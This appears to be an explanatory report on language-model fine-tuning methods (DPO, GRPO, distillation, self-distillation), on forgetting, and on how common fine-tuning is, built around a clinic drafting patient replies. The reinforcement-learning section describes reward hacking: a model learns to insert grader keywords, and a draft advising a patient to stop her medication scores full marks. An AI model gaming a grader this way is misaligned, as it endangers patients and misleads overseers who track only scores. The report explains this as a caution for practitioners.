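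Suppose the model has written two drafts for the patient who missed her tablets. One tells her in two sentences not to double the next dose and to phone if she feels unwell. The other gives the same advice in five paragraphs, and the nurse picks the short one. At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions are 1, both logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training makes the short draft twice as likely and the long one half as likely, the bracket becomes log 2 − log 0.5, or 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. Training takes larger steps on pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round, and Rafailov and colleagues found that a model's output could degenerate without this weighting.

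The formula comes from assuming that every answer has a hidden quality score r, and that the chance someone prefers y_w to y_l is σ(r_w − r_l). For any such scores, the best model under the old method's penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to p_ref × exp(r/β). Rearranging gives r = β log(p/p_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, which leaves the expression inside σ in the formula.

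Because the loss depends only on a difference, it can fall while the model gets worse. If the short draft becomes half as likely and the long one a quarter as likely, the bracket is still positive, even though the model is now less likely to write the reply the nurse wanted. The loss also doesn't include her reason for choosing it. If the better draft is usually the shorter one, the model may just learn to be brief.

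### Reinforcement fine-tuning with a grader

In reinforcement fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts and a grader instead of example answers. The grader is a program that scores the model's answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes one such service, which the company is winding down. The service's graders return a score between 0 and 1. They can compare an answer with a reference, run code, or use another model to score the answer, and OpenAI suggests giving partial credit where that helps. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases*, early customers mainly used the service to write code that must pass tests, extract facts into a fixed format and apply complicated rules. At the clinic, the obvious use is sorting messages by urgency, with the nurses' past decisions as the reference answers.

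A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. The software then works out each answer's advantage, meaning how far its reward rᵢ is above or below the average for the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose the model sorts one message four times and earns rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The gradient step raises the probability of every token in the first and fourth answers and lowers the probability of every token in the other two, regardless of which sentences within an answer are good or bad.

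The exact numbers depend on the version of the method. *OR Else* (2026), which proposes a change to it, notes that conventions for the standard deviation differ. Dividing by three instead of four when averaging the squared differences would give advantages of ±0.87. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the division by the standard deviation, which would give ±0.5.

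If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. This is why OpenAI warns that a model which never succeeds at a task cannot improve at it this way. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts will produce a right answer in only about 4 percent of groups of four. Lucky guesses are also a problem, because training reinforces whatever reasoning came before them. If the only labels are "urgent" and "not urgent", a model that guesses at random earns full reward half the time. OpenAI advises making guessing harder, for instance by splitting broad categories into narrower ones.

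A flawed grader does more damage, because training will reinforce anything that scores well. Suppose the clinic wants better draft replies and writes a grader that gives 1 to any draft containing both "do not double" and "call us". The model writes four:

- The first gives correct advice and contains both phrases, so it earns 1.
- The second gives the same advice in other words and earns 0.
- The third is vague and earns 0.
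- The fourth contains both phrases but also tells the patient to stop taking her tablets, and it earns 1.

The rewards are again 1, 0, 0, 1. The dangerous draft gets the same +1 as the good one, while the correct draft without the phrases gets −1. After many such steps the model may put both phrases into every reply, even replies about parking. Practitioners call this reward hacking. In a blog post, the software company PromptLayer gives a similar warning about graders that look for keywords. The average score rises throughout, so the clinic will notice the problem only if somebody reads the drafts.

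In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer questions about images. They subtracted half a point from the score of any answer shorter than 20 words, to stop the models from collapsing into degenerate short replies.

### Distillation and on-policy distillation

Distillation uses a stronger model as the teacher, so it needs neither a grader nor human answers. In its simplest form, it is SFT on the teacher's answers, so the student is not trained to continue its own text.

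On-policy distillation provides that practice. In reinforcement learning, a model's behaviour is called its "policy", and on-policy training uses text that the model being trained has just written. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher computes its own probabilities for the next token at each position in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student begins a reply with "You can take", the teacher's probabilities show how to continue from there, even if the teacher would never have begun that way.

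The loss adds up the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at every position. This is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

where v runs over all the possible next tokens. If the teacher gives "not" a probability of 0.9 and "take" 0.1, and the student gives each 0.5, then D(teacher‖student) is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or 0.37. When the two agree, it is zero. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas GRPO gives it one score for a whole answer. In return, the developer needs the teacher's probabilities and not just its text.

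### Self-distillation fine-tuning

A clinic with example replies but no stronger model can use self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a method from MIT described in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026). One model serves as both teacher and student. The student sees only the question, while the teacher also sees an example answer, followed by the instruction "Now answer with a response of your own". The student writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's, as in on-policy distillation.

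The method depends on the teacher being good and close to the original model. The team checked both on a task of choosing the right software tool for a request and filling in its settings. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights, solved 42 percent of the problems unaided and 100 percent with the example answer in its prompt. With the example, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model after SFT. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. A frozen teacher fell behind as the student improved, and using the student's latest weights made training unstable.

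Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) promotes SDFT with a chart of the MIT team's tool-use results. The original paper also reports what happened to six other abilities:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Before training | After SFT | After SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use accuracy | 42.9% | 63.2% | 70.6% |
| Following formatting instructions | 74.3% | 49.8% | 71.9% |
| Average of six other abilities | 65.5% | 56.0% | 65.4% |

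A two-step alternative did nearly as well on the other abilities. It used ordinary SFT first, then on-policy distillation on general prompts with the original model as the teacher. The average recovered to 63.7 percent, and tool-use accuracy stayed at 63.1 percent.

SDFT can also preserve a model's ability to reason at length. SFT on medical answers that contained no reasoning cut the accuracy of the reasoning version of Olmo 3 from 31.2 to 23.5 percent and shortened its responses by almost a third. SDFT on the same answers raised accuracy to 43.7 percent and kept most of the original response length.

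The method took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, because small models make less use of an example in the prompt. Student models also picked up stray phrases such as "Based on the text..." from a teacher model that had been given a text.

SDFT's advantage on tool use may come largely from the choice of settings. The MIT team picked the SFT settings that scored best on the new task, without regard to forgetting. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, searched learning rates and batch sizes themselves on the same model. Both methods gained 28.5 points on tool use, while SFT lost 2.7 points and SDFT 2.1 on a broader set of earlier abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so the original gap of 7.4 points is about seven questions. Joshi and colleagues also used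 those questions to choose their settings, which probably inflates both methods' scores. SDFT kept a clear lead on questions from the American bar exam, where it gained 26.7 points and lost 5.4 on earlier abilities, while SFT gained 23.3 and lost 9.9.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less than SFT

Several studies found that reinforcement learning does less damage to a model's other abilities than SFT does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use. Models trained with GRPO improved at the new task while their scores on unrelated tests hardly changed, whereas SFT brought similar improvements but large losses on those tests. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights, and their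 tests of forgetting included two of safety behaviour. Tang and colleagues found large losses of general ability in their SFT models, but almost no loss of instruction-following in models that had gone through reinforcement learning.

*RL's Razor* proposes that forgetting depends on how far training moves the model's outputs from the original ones. It illustrates this with a small network trained to indicate whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, where any even digit counted as a right answer for an even image. Suppose the network, shown a 4, originally gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "0" a probability of 0.1 and "7" a probability of 0.3. Reinforcement learning strengthens right answers in proportion to how often the network already gives them. It therefore moves the network towards about 0.86 for "4" and 0.14 for "0", where the divergence from the original, D(new‖original), is 0.36.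 If the SFT label happens to be "0", training moves the network towards certainty in "0", and the divergence is 2.30. Both networks would be perfectly accurate, but SFT would have moved the outputs much further. The clinic's replies are similar, since there are many good ways to tell a patient not to double a dose and SFT trains the model towards the nurse's wording.

Across training methods, the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting for the small network and 71 percent for the language models. When the researchers chose SFT labels that kept this divergence as low as possible, SFT caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting therefore seems to depend less on the algorithm than on the outputs it trains the model towards.

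Chen and colleagues also attributed the advantage to on-policy data. Removing GRPO's explicit penalty on drift made little difference in most of their tests. SFT forgot much less when the model wrote new training answers at the start of each epoch, but answers written only once, before training, were not enough. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports similar evidence. Its on-policy method, which combines self-distillation with rewards, balanced learning the new task and keeping old abilities better than GRPO did. SFT on the teacher's answers learned less and forgot more than the on-policy method.

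The evidence from 2026 is less favourable to reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues suspected that earlier tests had been too easy, because some used datasets up to seven years older than the model, which it might have seen in pretraining. They trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen vision-language model on five recent tasks in succession. Its average on general tests fell from 59.5 to 53.1 percent with GRPO and to 44.9 percent with SFT, so GRPO caused less forgetting, but still a good deal. They also question using KL divergence on the new task as a guide to forgetting, since a model can behave much as before on new prompts and differently on old ones. In their analysis, limiting forgetting depends on keeping divergence low on the earlier tasks, for which a downstream developer often has no data.

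A model can also forget within a single reinforcement-learning run. As it improves, prompts that it always gets right stop producing an advantage, so it stops training on them. To isolate this effect, Shen and colleagues collected the successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs and used them for SFT, once in their original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six combinations of model and subject. A Llama model learning to program lost 12.4 points of its earlier progress by the end of training with the original order, and 4.3 with the shuffled order. Mixing earlier successes back into training also reduced forgetting in reinforcement learning itself.

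Joshi and colleagues most directly challenge the idea that SFT inevitably causes forgetting. They reran the case in which Chen and colleagues had seen the worst forgetting from SFT, and found SFT settings that matched GRPO's gain with essentially no loss of other abilities. On tool use, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced accuracy by 1 point but reduced the loss of other abilities by 9 points. Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate, but in their runs the model learned less. *RL's Razor* also varied the settings widely and still found a gap between SFT and RL, though on a smaller model. On balance, on-policy training seems to be less sensitive to poor settings, and careful SFT can come close to it on some tasks.

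Careful SFT requires the clinic to measure forgetting while it chooses a learning rate. Joshi and colleagues found no warning sign of forgetting in the training loss or the size of the weight changes. Most of the damage appeared when the model had to write text, including refusals of harmful requests, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly steady. A small set of tests may be enough, since three of the nine, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals, led to the same choice of settings as the full set.

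The choice among these methods depends largely on what the clinic can supply.

| Method | Data needed | What training optimises | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Prompts with good answers | Probability of those answers | Copies their flaws; forgets other abilities if the learning rate is too high |
| DPO | Prompts with a preferred and a rejected answer | Gap between the two answers, relative to the reference model | Both answers become less likely; model learns a side feature such as brevity |
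| Reinforcement fine-tuning | Prompts and a grader | Score of the model's own answers | Reward hacking; no progress on tasks the model never gets right |
| Distillation from a stronger model | Prompts and the teacher's answers | Probability of the teacher's answers | Copies the teacher's errors; student handles its own mistakes badly |
| On-policy distillation | Prompts and the teacher's token probabilities | Match with the teacher on the student's own text | Copies the teacher's errors |
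| SDFT | Prompts with example answers | Match with the same model when it can see the example | Weak teaching from small models; stray phrases |

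## How widely fine-tuning is used, and whether it is dominant

Whether fine-tuning is the dominant way to adapt language models may depend on whether we count the models people publish, the methods researchers study, the products companies run or the requests those products answer. These counts can differ widely. Suppose a clinic fine-tunes a model, uploads it to a public website along with three quantised copies, and uses it to draft 200 replies a day. A hospital chain writes a good prompt for a closed model and drafts 20,000 replies a day. If nobody else used language models, fine-tuning would account for all four published models, half of the products and about 1 percent of the requests.

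### How fine-tuning became the norm

The belief that fine-tuning is the standard method dates from 2018, when two papers made it the standard. Early that year, Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published ULMFiT, a method for classifying text. They pretrained a network on Wikipedia, trained it further on text from the target field, such as film reviews, and then trained it to sort that text into categories. With 100 labelled examples, it matched a network trained from scratch on 100 times as many. In October, Google researchers released BERT, which set records on 11 language tasks. BERT predicts missing words and does not write answers, so developers could not simply give it instructions. To build a spam filter, a developer added a small new layer and trained the whole model on labelled messages. For the next task, the developer started again from the original weights.

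GPT-3 made fine-tuning optional in 2020. OpenAI tested it on dozens of tasks using only instructions and examples in the prompt. It often did well, although fine-tuned models still beat it on many tasks. It had 175 billion weights, about 500 times as many as the larger version of BERT, and OpenAI kept them private, so most users could only write prompts.

Between 2021 and 2024, fine-tuning became cheap and easy to buy. LoRA appeared in 2021, and OpenAI began to offer fine-tuning of GPT-3 the same year. From 2023, Meta's Llama models gave anyone who could rent a chip a good model to fine-tune. OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and later reported that thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. That is an average of 20 or more models per organisation, so many were probably trial runs. A year after the launch, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning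 now available for GPT-4o* (2024) announced the same service for a much stronger model.

### Published models

Hugging Face is the main website for sharing open-weight models, and many claims about the spread of fine-tuning rest on what people upload there. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected the records of 1.86 million models on the site. They worked out which models came from which from uploaders' labels, which distinguish fine-tuned models, adapters, quantised copies, and merges that combine the weights of several models.

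IBM's language model Granite 3.1 had 18 direct descendants, of which 13 were quantised (compressed) copies and five were fine-tuned. The family's other 128 models, which extended it to five generations, all descended from two of the fine-tuned models. Counting only the first generation would therefore understate how much of the family's growth came from building on fine-tuned models.

Uploaders supply the labels, so the trees miss any derivative whose uploader did not name its parent. A third of the models also had no documentation page, and Laufer and colleagues found that these pages tend to get shorter and rely more on templates from one generation to the next.

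The largest families are far bigger than Granite's. Qwen, a series of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, had 151,448 derivatives, according to a Hugging Face report of August 2026 quoted by the technology analyst firm Constellation Research. That was 4.7 times Llama's total, and people were adding about 180 to 210 more each day. Qwen's total had passed 170,000 by the end of November, according to *Hugging Face最新报告* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news article about Hugging Face's next report. Alibaba has released just over 460 open models, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026), so outsiders' versions outnumber the originals by more than 300 to 1.

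The number of derivatives depends heavily on how they are defined. In its spring 2026 report, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen. Alibaba's figure, in Rai's article, is over 300,000. None of these is a count of fine-tuned models. The third-largest source of derivatives in the August report was Unsloth, an account that publishes quantised models and versions prepared for others to fine-tune. Chip companies also upload many conversions. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese financial news site's article on the August report, the chip maker AMD uploaded many converted versions of very large models in the first seven months of 2026 but no original model of that size.

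Most uploads also attract very little use. The same article reports that 85.6 percent of models have had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime, and that 1.5 percent of models account for 99.2 percent of downloads. Hugging Face's spring report put the share with fewer than 200 downloads at only about half. Growth in the number of models cannot explain the difference. The site went from 2.43 million models to 2.96 million between January and July, and even if nobody had used any of the new ones, the share would have risen only to about 59 percent. The two reports must have counted differently, but on either figure a typical published model has few users. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, an analysis from the newsletter Interconnects, tries to exclude unused models by counting only derivatives with more than five downloads, which is a low threshold. Qwen still leads on that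 measure.

Downloads are an uncertain guide to the use of language models. Among models of known size, those with fewer than 1 billion weights account for 83 percent of downloads, according to 华尔街见闻. Hugging Face reports that models with hundreds of millions of weights are used for tasks such as search, tagging and document processing, and that automated software tests inflate their download counts. The most downloaded model in the data that Laufer and colleagues collected detects explicit images. Small models like these follow the approach developers used with BERT, training a separate model for each task, and their downloads are weak evidence of how companies adapt chat models.

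A count of published models favours fine-tuning because prompting and retrieval do not produce a new model to upload. The count also misses some fine-tuning, since companies often keep models they fine-tune for their own use private. Hugging Face data can show that people fine-tune open-weight models in large numbers, but not that they do so more often than they write prompts.

### Research practice

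Research that uses fine-tuning is harder to count, because nobody registers methods the way people upload models. The subject is large, though: Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on improved versions of just one method, LoRA. Fine-tuning suits academic work because a researcher can fine-tune a small open-weight model for a few dollars, measure it before and after, and publish the weights for others to check. An experiment on a closed model can become impossible to repeat once the supplier retires the model.

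For the same reasons, what researchers study is a poor guide to what companies do. Pan and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as popular in research, yet only one of the 20 teams they interviewed used a model trained that way. Academics have also built programs that search for better prompts, but only 9 percent of the deployed agents in a separate survey by the same researchers used one. In 79 percent, people wrote the prompts themselves, sometimes with help from a model. Fine-tuning is a major research method, and was almost the only one for BERT and its successors. Researchers now also study prompting, retrieval and agents, and fine-tuning's exact share of research is unclear.

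### Deployed products

The best evidence on products comes from those 20 interviews, which Pan and colleagues held between April and November 2025. Each covered an agent with real users, though six were still pilots. Fourteen teams did not change their models' weights. Five used supervised fine-tuning, two of them consistently and three only for selected corporate clients, where training data was available and the cost was justified. The remaining team, which worked on scientific discovery, used reinforcement learning.

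Two teams said existing models already met their needs. Others objected to the effort of training and retraining. Teams rarely chose a smaller, tuned model to save money, because the cost of running a top model was negligible next to the pay of the doctors or senior engineers who would otherwise do the work. Seventeen of the 20 teams used closed models, which a customer can fine-tune only if the supplier offers it.

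The three teams with open-weight models chose them because they had too many requests to pay a supplier for each one, or because regulations stopped them from sharing data. One of these teams had fine-tuned a model for maintaining computer infrastructure and ran it on chips the company already owned. The need for speed may also favour fine-tuning. Four teams had systems that had to answer within a fixed time, and three of them used fine-tuned models. Small models answer faster than large ones, and fine-tuning can make up for some of the ability they lack.

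The often-quoted figure of "70 percent" represents 14 of the study's 20 interviews. The abstract gives it alongside percentages from the survey, which covered 86 deployed systems, so a reader could easily mistake it for a survey result. If the 20 teams had been a random sample, a 95 percent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 48 to 85 percent.

Pan and colleagues started with teams they knew at large technology companies and then widened the search, so the sample was not random. Most of the teams were in the Americas, and company policies affected who could take part. The researchers present their findings as evidence of how developers approach the work, not as fixed estimates of how common each method is.

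It is hard to tell which way the sample is biased. Large technology companies have more of the staff and chips needed for fine-tuning than ordinary businesses do, so the study may overstate how often ordinary businesses fine-tune. But it may understate fine-tuning overall, because it covered only agents, which carry out tasks in several steps and benefit from a strong general model. It left out systems such as one that sorts a million invoices into 12 categories, for which a company has a much better reason to train a small model. Some products also contain specialised parts trained by someone else. For instance, three of the teams paired general models with ones for particular fields such as chemistry.

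### Requests served

Companies seldom publish their traffic by model, and those that run tuned models on their own computers need not report it to anyone. Open-weight models handled nearly a third of the AI requests on Vercel, a platform for hosting web applications, in June 2026, according to 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. That figure does not separate tuned models from untuned ones. If half of those requests went to fine-tuned versions, which is probably too high an estimate, they made up about a sixth of all AI requests on the platform. Fine-tuned closed models would add to that share.

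The same article lists the most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many suppliers. The top six came from Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Tencent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was seventh. All seven are the developers' own releases rather than adaptations by others. This is weak evidence of how common adaptations are, however, because people use such a service mainly for standard models.

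Small tuned models are cheap to run, but saving money is a weaker reason to fine-tune when off-the-shelf models are also cheap and good. 龙 cites an estimate that about 60 percent of companies had limited their AI spending in some way by June 2026. The estimate comes from UBS, an investment bank that sells research to people who trade AI shares. The bank's analysts identified "model routing" as a main response, in which companies send simple requests to a cheap model and keep an expensive one for difficult requests. The cheap model can be an off-the-shelf one. 凤凰网科技 describes a web-design test in which GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with a list price of $4.40 per million output tokens, beat Claude Fable 5, which cost $50.

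A few heavily used products could still make fine-tuning more common among requests than among products. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells software for monitoring AI systems. Voss argues that a tiny elite, including the makers of the code editor Cursor, now trains models more than ever, while everyone else improves the prompts, tools and tests around a model. If Voss is right, one company's decision to fine-tune could affect more requests than those of a thousand small businesses. The share of requests that reach a tuned model is therefore the most uncertain of the four figures, although nothing in the available data suggests it is a majority.

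### OpenAI closes its service

In May 2026, OpenAI began to shut down the service that had made fine-tuning easy to buy. OpenAI set out three steps:

- From 7 May, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could not start.
- From 2 July, only organisations that had used a tuned model in the previous 60 days could train another.
- From 6 January 2027, nobody will be able to start a new job on the self-serve platform.

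The company promised that existing tuned models would keep running until it retired their base models, but those retirements soon followed. An earlier version of OpenAI's timetable, *Deprecations*, scheduled fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini for shutdown on 23 October 2026. On 14 October, the company gave three months' notice for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their smaller versions. In some cases, it offers dedicated capacity to customers who still need a model after its shutdown.

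OpenAI gave its reasons in an email quoted by Sawers. It wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing fewer uses that required fine-tuning. A year earlier, in its guide for businesses, the company had compared an ordinary GPT model to an off-the-rack suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

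OpenAI could see its customers' demand directly, so its judgement is some evidence. But it had also helped to reduce that demand by not offering fine-tuning for its newest models. One developer in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's forum, pointed out that customers could use supervised fine-tuning only on versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning only on o4-mini. In May 2026 they therefore had to choose between training a model about a year old and writing a prompt for GPT-5.5. Many chose the prompt, but they might have fine-tuned GPT-5.5 if they had been able to. Another participant guessed that OpenAI wanted its chips for other work, a reason the email did not give.

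Outside commentators mostly agreed with the company, though several had a commercial interest in doing so. Rinat Abdullin, who runs an AI consultancy, wrote on LinkedIn that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with good prompts, tools and quality control. Sawers concludes that engineering effort has moved to the software around the model, but he writes for Tessl, which sells such software. He also recalls a 2023 interview in which Howard, who co-wrote the ULMFiT paper, admitted that he still did not know how to fine-tune language models properly. Howard advised replacing the usual practice with continued pretraining. That is still fine-tuning in the sense used here, so he was objecting to the usual method, not to changing the weights.

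### What other suppliers offer

Customers who want to fine-tune a model can still go elsewhere. Sawers reported in May that Google offered managed fine-tuning of Gemini, and that Amazon's Bedrock service offered it for Anthropic's Claude. In December 2025, Amazon launched Nova Forge, which lets customers start from a partly trained version of its Nova models and mix their own data with Amazon's. The other main option is to use a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face notes that Thinking Machines offers only open-weight models on Tinker.

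| Supplier | What customers can fine-tune | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Older GPT models | Active existing customers only; no new jobs from 6 January 2027 |
| Microsoft | GPT-4.1 | Tuned versions can run for a year after training ends |
| Google | Gemini, through Vertex AI | On offer in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude, through Amazon Bedrock | On offer in May 2026 |
| Amazon | Nova, through Nova Forge | Launched December 2025 |
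| Thinking Machines | Open-weight models, through Tinker | LoRA adapters; price per token |
| Together AI, Fireworks AI | Open-weight models | Price per token |
| Apple | Its on-device model | No adapters from version 27 of its operating systems |

OpenAI and Apple, which sell products built around their own models, have both pulled back from offering fine-tuning. Thinking Machines, Together AI and Fireworks AI sell training on models that other companies publish, so each new open-weight release gives them another model to offer. A customer who would once have tuned a GPT model can now train Kimi-K3.1-Pro on Tinker. The growth in suppliers does not prove that more customers are fine-tuning, because some may have only switched suppliers. The suppliers' price lists do not show how many jobs they run.

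The change may widen the gap that Voss describes. OpenAI's service let a small business upload a file and receive a working model hosted by OpenAI. To use an open-weight model instead, the business has to choose among many base models and often find somewhere to run the fine-tuned version. That is a serious obstacle for a clinic, though not for a company with its own machine-learning team.

### Which claim of dominance survives

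The evidence on products may undercount fine-tuning. Private models do not appear on Hugging Face, and interviews about agents do not cover the narrow classifiers that developers have been training since BERT. A team may also buy a component without knowing that the supplier fine-tuned it. Even without these hidden cases, six out of 20 teams is a large minority for a method that requires data, skilled staff and repeated retraining.

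Fine-tuning could be the main way of adapting chat models only if the undercount were enormous, because developers who fine-tune a model usually write a prompt for it as well. Prompting is part of nearly every product of this kind, while only some developers also fine-tune. Even the teams that fine-tuned their own versions generally used unmodified models alongside them. Fine-tuning may also have become less common since the interviews, because newer models follow instructions better and OpenAI has closed its fine-tuning service to new customers.

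The claim that fine-tuning is dominant holds for small models that do one narrow task, where training on labelled examples has been normal practice since 2018. It holds more loosely for published open-weight models, where derivatives vastly outnumber originals but an unknown share are only compressed or converted copies. The claim probably seems plausible largely because "fine-tuning" can also include post-training by the original developer, which is not evidence of how often downstream developers change a model's weights. They appear to do so in a minority of products built on chat models. This limits how many systems a problem specific to downstream fine-tuning can affect, though a single one of those systems may have millions of users.

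## When changing the weights improves specialised work

A general model may do specialised work badly because it lacks the facts, writes in the wrong format or style, cannot do the task reliably, or is too slow or expensive. At the clinic, a model might never have seen the missed-dose protocol, write five paragraphs where two sentences would do, misjudge which messages are urgent, or cost too much for thousands of routine replies. Retrieval usually supplies missing facts, and a good prompt often fixes the format. The case for fine-tuning is stronger when the model lacks a skill or costs too much.

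### Missing facts

*Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) calls retrieval the default in business systems that answer questions about documents the model's developer did not train on. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether training could do as well, using events too recent for their models to have seen. They collected Wikipedia's descriptions of 2024 events in the United States and had GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 write more than 10,000 questions about them. Each question required combining several facts and had four possible answers, so guessing would score 25 percent. The three models they tested, with about 7 billion weights each, are small and old by current standards.

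For retrieval, software found 20 passages for each question and put the best four in the prompt, along with three worked examples. For continued pretraining, the researchers trained LoRA adapters on the articles. For SFT, they trained adapters on questions about the events, paired with the correct answers.

| Model | Original | Continued pretraining | Retrieval | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.6% | 32.0% | 65.4% | 81.3% |
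| Llama2-7B | 27.8% | 32.9% | 67.2% | 83.2% |
| Llama2-7B-Instruct | 32.6% | 39.2% | 75.3% | 88.4% |

SFT scored highest, but it had an advantage that a clinic would rarely have. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the training questions and GPT-4 wrote the test questions, but both worked from the same passages, so the training data probably contained many of the tested facts, already in the form of questions and answers. The SFT models may also have learned what the right answer to a machine-written question tends to look like. To get the same benefit, a clinic would have to write training questions covering most of what patients would ask.

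Continued pretraining may have done badly partly because of its settings. The adapters covered only some of the attention matrices, and Thinking Machines found that attention-only adapters learn slowly. The learning rate of 0.00001 was also low for LoRA. The wording of the training text also matters. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) cites earlier work in which varied paraphrases of new information were important to how well a model learned it. In another study it cites, models trained on questions and answers about recent news learned little.

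Retrieval depends on finding the right passage. If the software retrieves the protocol for a different drug, the model will probably follow it and give the patient bad advice that cites a real source. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods* cites other research finding that fine-tuning and retrieval can work well together, so the clinic could train a model to use its documents while still keeping the facts in them.

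### Whether training on new facts encourages fabrication

A model may also learn to make things up if its training examples contain many facts it has no way of knowing. Suppose many of the nurses' old replies mention test results that were in the patient's chart but not in the prompt. SFT makes those replies more likely, so it trains the model to state results it has not been given. The model may then invent results for new patients.

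A direct test would vary only the share of unfamiliar facts in the training data and count how many false facts the model then invented. The recent evidence is less direct. In *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models*, Paramkusham (2026) trained three models with 1 to 2.6 billion weights on health, law and finance, then tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that language models often answer fluently but falsely. Gemma-2 2B lost 5.6 to 6.9 points out of 100 after training on health or finance, while Llama 3.2 1B gained about 2 points after training on law or finance. Specialised training can evidently make a model less truthful, but it does not always do so. TruthfulQA covers general questions, so these results do not show whether the models invented facts about medicine or law.

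### Format, style and judgement

A written instruction is the easiest way to control format, and one reason OpenAI gave for closing its fine-tuning service was that newer models are good at following such instructions. Training is more useful for preferences that experts can recognise but would struggle to write down in full.

Thomson Reuters, an information company that trained its own legal model, faced this problem with contracts. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) gives the example of an indemnity, a promise to cover someone else's losses, which deserves close attention in most commercial agreements but rarely in a confidentiality agreement. The company could put that rule in a prompt, but lawyers make a great many such distinctions. So it had qualified lawyers spend thousands of hours choosing between possible answers for clients in particular situations.

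Cursor, which makes a code editor, used reinforcement learning to shape its model's behaviour. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the training penalised the model for leaving items on its to-do lists unfinished. The model developed other unwanted behaviours during training, such as writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and the developers sometimes added further rewards to correct them. To justify this much work, a company should check that the trained model does better than the original model does with a carefully written prompt.

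### A missing skill

Giving a model documents may not be enough when a task takes practice. The software company C3 AI has its own system for defining data and programs, which does not appear in public training data. Lorica (2026) reports in *What I learned from companies training their own models* that models using retrieval alone passed 11 percent of the company's internal coding tests. Agents and tools raised the pass rate of leading general models to around 60 percent, but each response took roughly two minutes.

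C3 AI then trained its own model, Narwhal, for this kind of work. The two pass rates show that software around a general model can close much of the gap without any training. Measuring how much training adds would require Narwhal's score and response time on the same tests.

Cursor's figures do compare a tuned model with its own base. Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with about a trillion weights from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor continued pretraining the model on a mixture that was mostly code, then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in a close copy of its own product. Moonshot reported the scores in brackets using its own software, and Cursor measured the others using Cursor's software.

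| Test | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| CursorBench: requests from Cursor's own engineers | 36.0% | 61.3% |
| Terminal-Bench: tasks on a computer's command line | 47.3% (50.8%) | 61.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual: bugs in public software | 65.1% (73.0%) | 73.7% |

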